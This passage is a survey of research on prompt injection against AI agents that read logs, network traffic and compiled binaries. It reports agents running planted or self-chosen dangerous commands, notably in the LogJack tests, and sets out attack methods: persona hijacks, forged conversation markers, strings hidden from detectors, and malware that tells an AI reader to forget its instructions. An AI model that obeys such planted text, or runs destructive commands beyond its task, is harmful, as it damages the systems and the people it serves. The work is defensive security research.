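*The Trifecta* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a test on Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to Google Cloud customers. The researchers sent a mock victim's service a request with a message in its User-Agent header. When the victim asked the assistant to explain the log entry, its summary included the researchers' phishing link. The interface hid the full entry unless the user expanded it. The attacker needed no account with the victim, as long as the victim's service accepted requests from the internet.

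Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had been fixed. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That makes phishing harder but doesn't stop a planted message from altering a summary.

### How well models read traffic

A model can misread a packet capture even when no attacker is involved. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 19 questions about ordinary traffic. Some questions required only listing addresses, while others required finding connection attempts that got no reply. The models received the trace as text in their prompt and could not use tools.

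The researchers prepared each trace in two ways. The general version had one line per packet, with the time, addresses, protocol, length and a brief description. The filtered version, made from the same packets, kept only those that used the protocol in the question, with that protocol's header fields. The table gives the share of fully correct answers when the general version filled half or all of the space available in the model's prompt.

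| Model | General, half | General, full | Filtered, half | Filtered, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.0% | 39.0% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.2% | 23.2% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 9.5% | 30.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 6.3% |

Llama's scores look worse partly because it received about five times as many packets, since its prompt can hold more text. Even so, no trace had more than 2,130 packets, which is very small for a packet capture.

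Filtering cut the length of the prompt by about 60% on average. It did more to prevent wrong answers than to produce fully correct ones. The share of wrong answers fell in 11 of 12 settings and stayed the same in the other. The models still miscounted packets, and when a trace contained no packets of the right kind, most of them often invented an answer. They also sometimes reported that a connection had been completed when the other machine had refused it.

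These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. The filtering may also have a security benefit that Gosálvez-White and colleagues did not test. Their filtered traces consist of addresses, port numbers, flags and similar values, which leave an attacker almost nowhere to write a sentence.

*NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, 2026) uses software to do most of the reading. It runs GPT-5.5 in three roles: a decision maker that breaks the analyst's question into requests, a planner that turns each request into a series of steps, and an executor that writes and runs code for each step. The code can call 157 tools assembled from more than 50 published systems.

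The planner receives a table with one row per flow and more than 50 numerical columns, such as packet lengths and the gaps between packets. It also retrieves rules that connect these numbers to known attacks. One example is

$$\mathrm{Dur}(x)>600\ \wedge\ \mathrm{MeanPktLen}(x)<200\ \wedge\ \mathrm{MeanIAT}(x)>5\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{CryptoMining}(x),$$

where $x$ is a flow, $\mathrm{Dur}$ its duration, $\mathrm{MeanPktLen}$ its average packet length and $\mathrm{MeanIAT}$ the average time between packets. A long connection that carries small packets at long intervals may come from a program that is secretly mining cryptocurrency.

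Fu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of attacks the system finds. NetAgent scored at least 98.6% on eight of nine benchmarks and 92.4% on the ninth, which involved classifying traffic inside encrypted tunnels.

Older systems came close to NetAgent on many of these benchmarks but did badly on unfamiliar traffic. When the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on web attacks from another, the best scored about 3%, compared with 90.0% for NetAgent. NetAgent also still scored 95.1% after the researchers mixed in five times as much traffic from a real internet backbone, while the other systems fell to about 25%. The test dataset may not have been wholly new to NetAgent, though, because NetAgent's tools and rules came from published research and the dataset is a popular benchmark.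 The gap is still large enough to suggest that an agent with good tools reads traffic much better than a model given a text dump.

NetAgent's numerical table also leaves out payloads, the contents of the packets, which removes the simplest way to plant a message. Fu and colleagues excluded payloads because much traffic is encrypted and payloads change as applications are updated, not to prevent injection. Some of NetAgent's other tools examine packet contents or domain names, so text could still reach the model through their results. A sender also controls the size and timing of their packets, and could try to use these to make an attack look ordinary without planting any text. The researchers did not test traffic designed to mislead the agent.

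### Evidence that the attacker wrote

Security logs let an attacker put text in front of an agent without having to hope that it visits a particular webpage, because the defender's own software records suspicious traffic and gives it to the agent to examine. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request can contain both an attempted break-in and a message to whoever investigates it. The defender can't just discard the record, because it is the evidence of the attempt.

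Decoys give attackers even more room to write text into logs. A cloud decoy is a fake storage area that no employee has any reason to open, so any visit is suspicious. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) connects one to an agent that investigates each visitor. If the decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can choose the file names, which the cloud provider records exactly. None of the six earlier systems in the paper's comparison treated such records as untrusted.

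They recommend separating what the provider determined, such as the credential and source address, from what the visitor supplied, such as file names and the User-Agent header. Software should limit the length of the visitor's text and mark it as data before passing it to the model. Their prototype groups events into sessions using only provider-determined fields. It lacks the other protections, which they say it needs before production use.

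Pandey and Bhujang measured the effect of planted messages on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to run commands on a server, then added a message to one field that an outsider could control. They tried four kinds of message:

- a direct override, which orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions
- a persona hijack, which claims to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator
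- context manipulation, which imitates the formatting around the log or a verdict that someone has already reached
- an obfuscated message, which looks like encoded text

The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of message, task and defence used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The attack counted as successful if the model called a malicious log benign, played down or left out the malicious activity in a summary, or recommended doing nothing.

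The plain prompt had no defence. The other three put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. One of them also removed suspicious phrases, and another limited the model's output to a few fixed answers. The table shows the two kinds of message that worked best.

| Task and message | Plain prompt | Tags and warning | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed answers |
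|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never changed a classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Obfuscated messages never worked. These 0% success rates are also a rough control, because they show that GPT-4o mini could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect on it.

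Summaries were the most vulnerable. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, whereas a classifier has to choose a label. With the plain prompt, context manipulation spoiled 96% of the summaries but never made the model call the log benign, so a monitoring program that searched for false "benign" labels would have missed all of them.

On average over all tasks and messages, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers. For persona hijacks on classification, however, attacks succeeded 33% of the time with the tags and fixed answers, compared with 15% with the tags and warning alone. Fixed answers prevent the model from writing the attacker's words, but it can still choose "benign".

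These tests show that text in a log field can change a model's verdict, and that a harmless-looking label is not the only sign of a successful attack. Tests on one small, old model can't establish how often this happens with current models, or whether the same messages would work best on them. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time on classification with the plain prompt, but the actual rate was zero.

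### Agents that can run commands

A misled analyst assistant gives bad advice, but some agents can also change the systems they investigate. An outsider can often get text into a cloud log by entering something that causes an error, because the application copies the input into its error message. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as cloud debugging agents in April 2026. Shah wrote 32 log entries containing planted commands, many disguised as routine repair instructions, and tested each entry five times per model. The test software intercepted the commands instead of running them.

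The table also includes results for ten harmless entries. The last column shows what happened when the developer prompted the agent to investigate and report but not to repair anything.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command, harmless entries | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
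| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts only exact copies of the planted command, so it understates the attacker's influence. Kimi K2.5 ran the exact command in 11.9% of trials but some dangerous command in 42.5%. It ran no dangerous commands when given harmless entries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed it and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

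Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands at least as often when the log entries were harmless as when they contained an attack, so developers would have to worry about it even if its logs were completely trustworthy. Shah had not validated the pattern-matching rules used to classify commands as dangerous, so small differences in those rates mean little.

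Telling the agent only to report worked well on every model except Llama 3.3 70B, but somebody else then has to do the repair.

Microsoft's commercial prompt-injection filter caught 1 of the 32 entries and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same messages without the surrounding log text. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like normal operational content. In the earlier results for emails and app reviews, agents also followed text that seemed to belong.

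Attackers can mislead such agents through many kinds of operational data. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left false readings in a system's monitoring data. Agents that managed the system then damaged their own server clusters. A defence that cleaned the data according to its structure blocked these attacks without harming normal performance.

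### Checking the action instead of the text

If a model can't reliably tell a real instruction from a planted one, the software around it can check what it is about to do. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several others in *NetInjectBench*. Their agent receives a task from a network operator along with a ticket, alert, log excerpt or chat message, then chooses one of six simulated tools. Four collect routine information or open a ticket. The other two reveal the network's internal layout and change its configuration.

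The benchmark has 130 scenarios, of which 80 are attacks. Half of the attacks are open instructions to the agent to break the rules. The rest are more plausible and might include a false approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a supplier. Another 40 scenarios are harmless. The last ten involve a properly approved configuration change; without them, a defence that blocked every change would look perfect.

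The researchers ran the scenarios on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The table gives the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action and the share of approved changes that went ahead.

| Defence | Unsafe, open attacks | Unsafe, plausible attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
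| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Untrusted text marked off | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 100% |

How well warnings worked depended heavily on the model. With a warning in the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 3.8% of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 63.8%.

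The judge was a second call to the same model. Its input included the operator's task, the proposed action and some general rules, but not the ticket or log that might contain planted text. This lowered the unsafe rate to 10% overall. But the input also left out the approval records, so the judge couldn't reliably recognise a legitimate change. Shayoni and colleagues tested it only on attacks, and it might block much of the operators' real work.

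Blocking the configuration tool stopped all 30 approved changes (ten scenarios on three models). The tool that reveals the network's layout was still available, and all the remaining unsafe actions used it. An organisation that restricts only the tools that make changes can still leak information.

The final defence checks each proposed change against trusted records. The change must have an approval and a change-request number, the maintenance period must be open, and the tool, device and new settings must match the approval. Otherwise, the software substitutes a safe action such as fetching logs. A ticket claiming that the manager has approved the change has no effect, because the software never consults the ticket. At worst, planted text could trigger a configuration change that someone had already approved.

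The result of zero unsafe actions in 240 attacks follows almost directly from the rule, since none of the attacks had a matching approval. In a separate test, the researchers altered one or two details of the approval records in 90 cases, and the software blocked every change. Both results assume that the attacker can't alter the records themselves. They also depend on an organisation keeping records precise enough for software to check, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much work that takes.

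This defence can't prevent the false summaries in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. An agent can tell an analyst that nothing happened without requesting a tool, so the defence has no action to block.

None of these injection tests started from a packet capture. The researchers wrote log entries, tickets and chat messages directly, and a real capture tool might shorten a planted message, alter its punctuation or leave out the field. It is therefore unknown how often a message would survive from packet to prompt. The studies also did not test a general computer-use agent that opens a capture in Wireshark and reads the text from its screen. Such an agent would plausibly be vulnerable, but this is only an inference from how other agents responded to text in emails and webpages.

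### What an agent's own traffic reveals

Network traffic can also expose what an agent is doing, even if nobody tries to mislead it. Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their size, direction or timing. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on them. The methods identified which of five broad kinds of task the agent was doing with 43% to 73% accuracy. They were over 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that called every run harmless would also have scored 90.4%. Seven methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. They did best when the agent attacked a website, which produces distinctive traffic, and several missed every case in which it wrote malicious code. An employer could use such methods to audit agents without reading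 private content, and an eavesdropper could use them to learn what someone's agent is working on. Some of the data came from controlled local environments, so the timing on a real network may differ.

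## Compiled programs and other binary files

The author of a compiled program chooses everything in the file that an agent reads, whereas someone who plants text in a network log by visiting a website controls only a few fields of each record. Malware rarely comes with its source code, so security analysts have to examine the compiled program, and they increasingly have an agent examine it first.

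### How an agent reads a program

A compiler converts source code, written in a language such as C, into machine code that a processor can execute. The programmer's comments disappear on the way, and so do most of the names that made the source readable. A language model can do little with the resulting bytes, so the agent relies on tools that recover partial descriptions of the program:

- strings, the readable runs of characters in the file, such as error messages and web addresses
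- symbols, the surviving names of functions and other parts of the program
- disassembly, which lists the machine code one processor instruction at a time
- decompiler output, which reconstructs approximate source code

Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, produces all four. The GhidraMCP add-on lets a language model call Ghidra's functions, for instance to decompile part of a program or list its strings. The results enter the prompt as text, alongside the analyst's question.

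*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three kinds of reverse-engineering task, using 30 programs. The models succeeded in 91.9% of attempts when the program contained nothing misleading and 79.4% when it contained harmless extra content, so clutter alone seems to cause mistakes. The programs were synthetic and did nothing malicious, and the models worked on fixed tasks instead of exploring freely. An agent working alone on real malware, which is written to be hard to read, would probably do worse.

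### One planted string, from source code to report

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026), Crawford, Phillips and McClure attacked an agent of this kind at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The agent used the open model Qwen3-8B with GhidraMCP and Cline, a program that manages the conversation between a model and its tools. One test program only prints "Hello, World!", but the researchers wanted the agent to report that the program prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers.

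The researchers first wrote a second program that printed those numbers, decompiled it and saved the result. They put this text into the hello-world program as a string, adding a sentence before it to dismiss the earlier decompiler output as faulty and a sentence after it to dismiss anything that might follow. Compilers usually discard unused strings, so the researchers made the hello-world program refer to this one without changing the program's output. The compiled file therefore contained the string as ordinary data.

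When the agent had to explain the program, it used Ghidra to decompile the main function. The output was correct and included the planted string, which is part of that function. Cline then added the output to the conversation. The string imitated the conversation's format, so it read as if the model had noticed an error, called the decompiler again and received a corrected answer. The model described the "corrected" program and reported that the file prints Fibonacci numbers.

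No tool malfunctioned at any point. The forged text worked much like the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' tests.

The researchers found the two sentences with a modified version of AutoDAN, an automated search modelled on evolution. It scores a list of sentence pairs, keeps the best, recombines their parts and swaps in synonyms. As with a pixel pattern, the aim is to make the attacker's target text, here the false report, as probable as possible. But this search changes words, and the result must survive compilation and decompilation.

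The attack worked on all four programs tested. Two of them had a second function, which needed its own planted string. Wording found on Qwen3-8B also worked on gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one case, gpt-oss-120b listed the text that the program prints, including "Hello, World!", but still concluded that the program prints Fibonacci numbers. In another, it explained the leftover code as something the programmer had reused.

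All four programs are beginners' exercises, and Crawford and colleagues don't report a success rate over repeated trials. Ghidra also cuts off strings after 2,048 characters, which leaves room only for a simple decoy. A person reading the decompiled code would immediately notice the long, strange string, so the attack mainly threatens systems where nobody reads the code.

### Catching the string before the model reads it

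In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) generated 20 programs containing prompt injections and tried to detect the injected text before it reached the model. Without a defence, the attack worked on all 20 programs with Qwen3-8B and on 13 with gpt-oss-120b.

The planted strings imitated the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, so the researchers' first detector searched for those markers. Compiled C programs rarely contain anything similar, and the detector raised no false alarms in their tests. But when the researchers changed the punctuation of the forged markers, it missed all 20 programs. The altered strings still fooled Qwen3-8B on 8 programs and gpt-oss-120b on 10. The attack's success fell less against the larger model, perhaps because that model was better at recognising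 what the unfamiliar markers imitated.

The second detector, a small neural network classifier, used the internal activity of another language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge whether a tool's output contained an attack. On held-out examples it caught every attack, and five out of six alarms were correct. These scores may be imprecise, because they could have come from a test set with only five malicious items and one false alarm.

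On the 20 generated programs, the classifier did better when it read the list of strings than when it read the decompiled functions. With the strings, it flagged all 20 for either style of marker. With the decompiled functions, it flagged only 15 of 24, or 17 of 24 with the altered markers. It may have missed more in the decompiler's output because the planted text is a smaller part of that output.

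Checking only the list of strings was unsafe because Ghidra's string lister and its decompiler recognise text in different ways. Crawford and McClure stored a string so that it reached the model through the decompiler but did not appear in the list. The classifier then had nothing to detect, and the attack worked on 18 of the 20 programs.

They also ran an adaptive attack, searching for text that both fooled the agent and seemed harmless to the classifier. When the classifier read decompiled functions, the search succeeded on 13 of the 20 programs. When it read the string list, the paper reports success on all 20 in one place and mentions two failures among 16 programs in another. With either input, the classifier missed most of the attacks designed to evade it. Training it on these attacks might help, but an attacker could then search for text that evades the retrained classifier.

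### Planted text in real malware

Malware authors were trying similar tricks before these experiments. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a Windows program called Skynet that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program contained a string instructing any AI reading the code to forget its instructions and report no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The program seemed half-finished, and it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, so its author may only have been experimenting.

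A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate attempt in working Mac malware. Gaslight steals browser data and the user's stored passwords, and gives its operator remote control of the machine. SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures. The markers around these messages imitate those an analysis system might use to separate its own instructions from the file. An agent that believed the messages might abandon its analysis as hopeless without being told that the file was safe.

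SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. VirusTotal's conventional scanning engines had not detected the sample when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but this is not evidence that the messages deceived an AI.

Other attackers have tried to make the model refuse to analyze a file. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. One JavaScript file in the Hades campaign begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and requests for forbidden material. The comment has no effect when the file runs, but a model that reads it may refuse to continue and never reach the malicious code below. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

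The only evidence in these accounts that Hades succeeded is an anecdote in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. Someone asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file, and the chat paused. The article calls this unscientific, and a security company's scanner might behave differently from a consumer chat service. Socket says conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the code does, still work.

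| Malware | What the planted text was meant to cause | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet, 2025 | A verdict that the file was clean | Failed against o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Gaslight, 2026 | An abandoned analysis | No test reported |
| Hades, 2026 | A refusal to analyse the file | One user's paused chat |
| GuardBreaker, 2026 | A refusal to analyse the file | Attempt described, no success shown |

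The effect of a refusal depends on the surrounding software. If the software treats a missing answer as a clean result, the attacker succeeds without changing the model's assessment of the file. If it sends the file to a person or another scanner, the comment has drawn attention to the malware. Developers can choose how the software handles refusals without improving the model.

### How often planted comments work

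Two security companies have measured the effect on larger collections. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines planted text in 84 malware samples that Cisco's security group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples belong to four families. The earliest, a short script called FRUITSHELL, contains a comment describing it as a harmless prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. The best techniques in the collection steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

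That rate is modest, but the text takes almost no effort to add and doesn't stop the malware from working. Existing detectors don't catch all planted text. Crawford and McClure's strings were readable by the model but missing from one tool's output, and their classifier often missed text that was in its input. Fetterman's argument that planted text is always detectable, because the model can only read it in plain form, is therefore too optimistic about existing detectors.

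In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its hosting platform padded with thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI. For the study that followed, *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), its researchers added varying numbers of such comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven unnamed models to judge the scripts, making a total of 18,400 calls.

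Twenty comments lowered the most vulnerable model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Adding many more comments often backfired, because models recognised the repetition as suspicious. Across the seven models, the average detection rate was 67.3% without comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

These averages probably exaggerate the effect of the wording, because files where comments make up a tiny share tend to be large. Cloudflare found that models detected nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without comments. Large files can be too long for a model's prompt, and a few malicious lines are harder to find among thousands of harmless ones. An attacker may therefore gain more by hiding the code in a large software library than by writing a persuasive comment.

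The scripts that Cloudflare tested reach the model as source code, as do FRUITSHELL, Hades's JavaScript and the script in the GuardBreaker case. A compiler would have removed their comments. The measured rates are therefore some evidence about models that look for malware, but only indirect evidence about agents that read decompiled programs.

### When a correct observation gets the wrong role

An agent can reach a false conclusion from a binary even if it never obeys an instruction. Santos-Grueiro's benchmark, RARE-Bench, from July 2026, separates three mistakes that involve text a tool has extracted correctly:

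- authority confusion, in which the agent treats text from the program as an instruction
- evidence confusion, in which it accepts a claim on weak support or counts one clue several times
- tainted-state promotion, in which it stores a guess and later treats it as an established fact

Suppose a program contains a note saying that it is a harmless file reader and needs no network checks. An analyst would want the agent to report the note. It would be a mistake for the agent to skip the checks, cite the note as proof that the program is harmless, or save "harmless" to its memory as a confirmed finding.

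Santos-Grueiro built the benchmark from ordinary C programs, some with inert stand-ins for malicious features. Each program has a clean version, an attacked version and a control with harmless additions. Automated checks confirmed that all three versions gave the same results on a fixed set of inputs, so different behaviour in those tests cannot explain a different verdict on the attacked version.

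The first and largest study explored ways of presenting a program to a model, using 11,520 model calls. Under the plain presentation, the models accepted the false conclusion in 7.9% of 480 attacked cases. A combination of warnings, labels and filters lowered this to 5.8%. The evidence is weak because the researcher could score only 1,778 of 5,760 pairs of clean and attacked responses, and chose the exact scoring targets after collecting the responses. The estimated effect of the attacks under the plain presentation was also compatible with zero.

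The second study was better controlled. It tested 20 new programs on each of two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with all the targets fixed in advance. Counts out of 40 below combine the results from both models.

### Obeying planted text

In the controlled study, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 attacked cases when the program's text was mixed into the prompt. They never proposed it for the clean versions. Presenting the same text as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 of 40 cases.

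A permission check outside the model then denied all 15 proposals. It compares each request with the allowed tools, permitted arguments, resource limits and the analyst's authorisations. Like the approval check in *NetInjectBench*, it ignores any permission claimed in untrusted text. The check allowed the matching action in all 40 cases where the analyst asked for it.

The permission check prevents a planted request from becoming an action, but it doesn't ensure that the agent does the analyst's task well. The models met the task's full requirements in only 8 of those 40 cases.

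The third study ran the agent with three real analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, on 16 more programs. The planted text reached the model in all 32 attacked sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The permission check therefore had no unsafe action to block, so how well it stops attacks in this more realistic setting is still unknown.

### Counting one clue three times

Tools often give different descriptions of the same part of a program. Suppose a program contains a label suggesting that it steals passwords, but no code that does so. The string lister reports the label, the decompiler shows a function that refers to it, and a third tool records it in a field called "possible capability". The agent's report then cites all three outputs for one claim, and a reader might reasonably think that the tools had found independent evidence.

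The benchmark's simpler check, the Support Gate, looks at the type of each record and whether the program can reach the relevant code. It then counts the records that qualify. The Provenance Gate applies the same rule but first groups records by origin. If $Q$ is the set of qualifying records and $o(r)$ is the origin of record $r$, the two counts are

$$N_{\text{support}}=|Q|,\qquad N_{\text{provenance}}=\big|\{\,o(r):r\in Q\,\}\big|.$$

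Suppose the rule requires at least two qualifying records, and all three records about the password label qualify. The Support Gate counts three and accepts the claim. The Provenance Gate finds that all three come from the same place in the file, so it counts them as one and rejects the claim. If a separate recording of the running program showed it copying the password store, the Provenance Gate would count two and accept the claim. The threshold of two is only for illustration, and the real rules also require evidence suited to the claim.

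The model can't read or edit the record of where each observation came from. Each observation has an identifier that the model cites in its report, and separate software uses it to look up the origin. Citing an identifier that doesn't exist has no effect.

| Claims tested | Accepted by the Support Gate | Accepted by the Provenance Gate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, controlled study | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
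| True claims, controlled study | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False claims with a shared origin, three real tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| True claims, three real tools | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| False claims about clean programs, three real tools | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

Both gates judged the same drafts, so differences in the model's wording can't explain the results. Santos-Grueiro also gave every record its own made-up origin. The Provenance Gate then made the same decision as the Support Gate in all 384 cases, which shows that grouping records by origin caused the improvement.

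The zeros follow largely from the design, since each attacked claim rested on repeated views of one source. The more informative results are that the models cited enough repeated records to get attacked claims past the simpler gate, and that grouping lost no true claims. As the last row of the table shows, grouping the evidence didn't correct any of the ordinary mistakes the models made about clean programs.

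In half of the 32 cases from the real tools, the records with a shared origin all pointed to one location. In the other half, they pointed to different locations but came from a common source earlier in the chain of extraction and processing. Grouping records by location alone still accepted all 16 false claims in this second half. To reject them, the software had to follow the chain back to the common source.

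The defence therefore depends on a complete record. It can't group two clues if nobody has recorded the connection between them, and clues with different recorded origins may still come from the same dishonest author. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that separate origins are independent. The study did not test real malware or agents that choose freely among tools, and its tests of false corroboration did not include an attacker who adapts to the grouping.

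Using one tool at a time avoided the false corroboration. The Support Gate did not accept the false claim in any of the 48 single-tool drafts, and 47 of them cited no qualifying record. The gates accepted all 16 true claims with Ghidra, but only 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr. Eight programs and two models are too few to rank the tools, but the results suggest that discarding tools can lose real findings.

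In all 32 cases from the real tools, the model's free-text answer repeated a false claim that the Provenance Gate had rejected. An analyst who read only that answer would have received the attacker's version. Santos-Grueiro then added software that builds the final report only from the gate's decisions, which removed the contradiction.

The same caution applies to agreement between models. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese report on the GuardBreaker research, ESET advises companies to check results with several models and human experts. Using several models may catch one model's mistake or refusal, but if they all read the same planted label, their agreement is not independent evidence of what the program does.

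### Storing a guess as a fact

An agent that works for days, or on many files, needs to save notes. If it saves a planted hint as a confirmed finding, a later session may accept the false claim without ever seeing the suspicious text in the original file.

Santos-Grueiro tested one round of saving and retrieving notes, with eight programs and two models. In 8 of 16 drafts, the model tried to save an unsupported claim as validated. The earlier check on claims downgraded all eight, and the software stored every note as an unconfirmed hypothesis from untrusted material. When the software retrieved the notes with these labels attached, the labels on all 16 were intact.

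The study also included a final check, the State Gate, which is meant to prevent a hypothesis from being recorded as a fact without new evidence. No model requested that change during retrieval, even when the researcher had flattened the notes into plain text, so the study doesn't show whether the check would work under attack. When new supporting evidence arrived, the agent validated the claim in 11 of 16 cases with labelled notes and 8 of 16 with flattened notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

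The results support keeping the labels, but they don't show how often planted guesses become accepted facts in ordinary use. The test covered only a single save and retrieval, while the problem would probably build up over many sessions.

### Documents that look different to a tool

A person and an agent can also see different content in the same document. A PDF may contain text that is white, hidden behind a picture or outside the visible page. A reader won't see this text, but a text-extraction tool may still return it. David C's example of a CV with a hidden sentence relies on this difference, though it is an illustration, not a reported attack.

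Comparing the extracted text with a picture of the page could reveal hidden sentences if the extraction tool returns them, but some differences are harmless, such as descriptions written for blind readers. More generally, the disagreement between Ghidra's two outputs suggests that software should inspect the same version of a file that the model will read, since a clean result from one tool doesn't show that another tool's output is clean.

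### Files that run

Some files can do damage without manipulating the model. The Hades packages steal passwords, access keys and other credentials from software developers. The theft begins when Python starts in some versions and when a program loads the package in others. The Hades packages include real bioinformatics packages whose visible Python code can look normal because the attackers put the trigger in a compiled component. An agent that reviewed only the readable source would miss the trigger.

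The campaign also includes packages with misspelled names or names that suggest AI tools. An agent with permission to install software could plausibly choose one by mistake, as a person could. Socket counted 471 affected package versions in the wider campaign but doesn't say whether an agent installed any of them.

*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a more direct danger to AI coding tools. The malware uses a stolen access token to add configuration files to every repository the victim can change. Some of these files tell a coding tool to run a program when a session begins or a folder opens. A developer who opens an infected copy in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code can start the credential-stealing program without installing anything. The tool runs the command with the developer's full permissions, in several cases without prompting for approval.

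According to Fogel, the campaign reached 73 Microsoft code repositories in June 2026. The attack may do its damage before the model has read anything, so training the model to resist injections would not help. The coding tool would have to ignore commands in a folder, or ask for permission to run them, until the user has decided to trust that folder.

With other downloads, the model does make the decisive mistake. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent downloaded and ran the researchers' script after reading a hostile image and some messages. A pop-up can start the same sequence by leading an agent to click a download button.

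Analysis agents face a related risk because they deliberately handle dangerous files. Check Point Research notes that some reverse-engineering agents can run commands on the analyst's machine. They may also call other programs to unpack a compressed file or make its code readable. ITmedia reports ESET's warning that attackers could hijack such calls to spread or execute malware, so it matters that these tools are isolated.

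A flaw in a file parser, the part of a program that interprets a file's format, could have the same result. A specially made file might take control of a document viewer or decompiler while the program is opening it, before the model receives any text. ESET's warning covers the tools an agent calls, but it describes a possible attack rather than one that has happened. An agent adds to the danger mainly by opening many untrusted files without a person present.

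## Filters, guards and warnings against hostile screens

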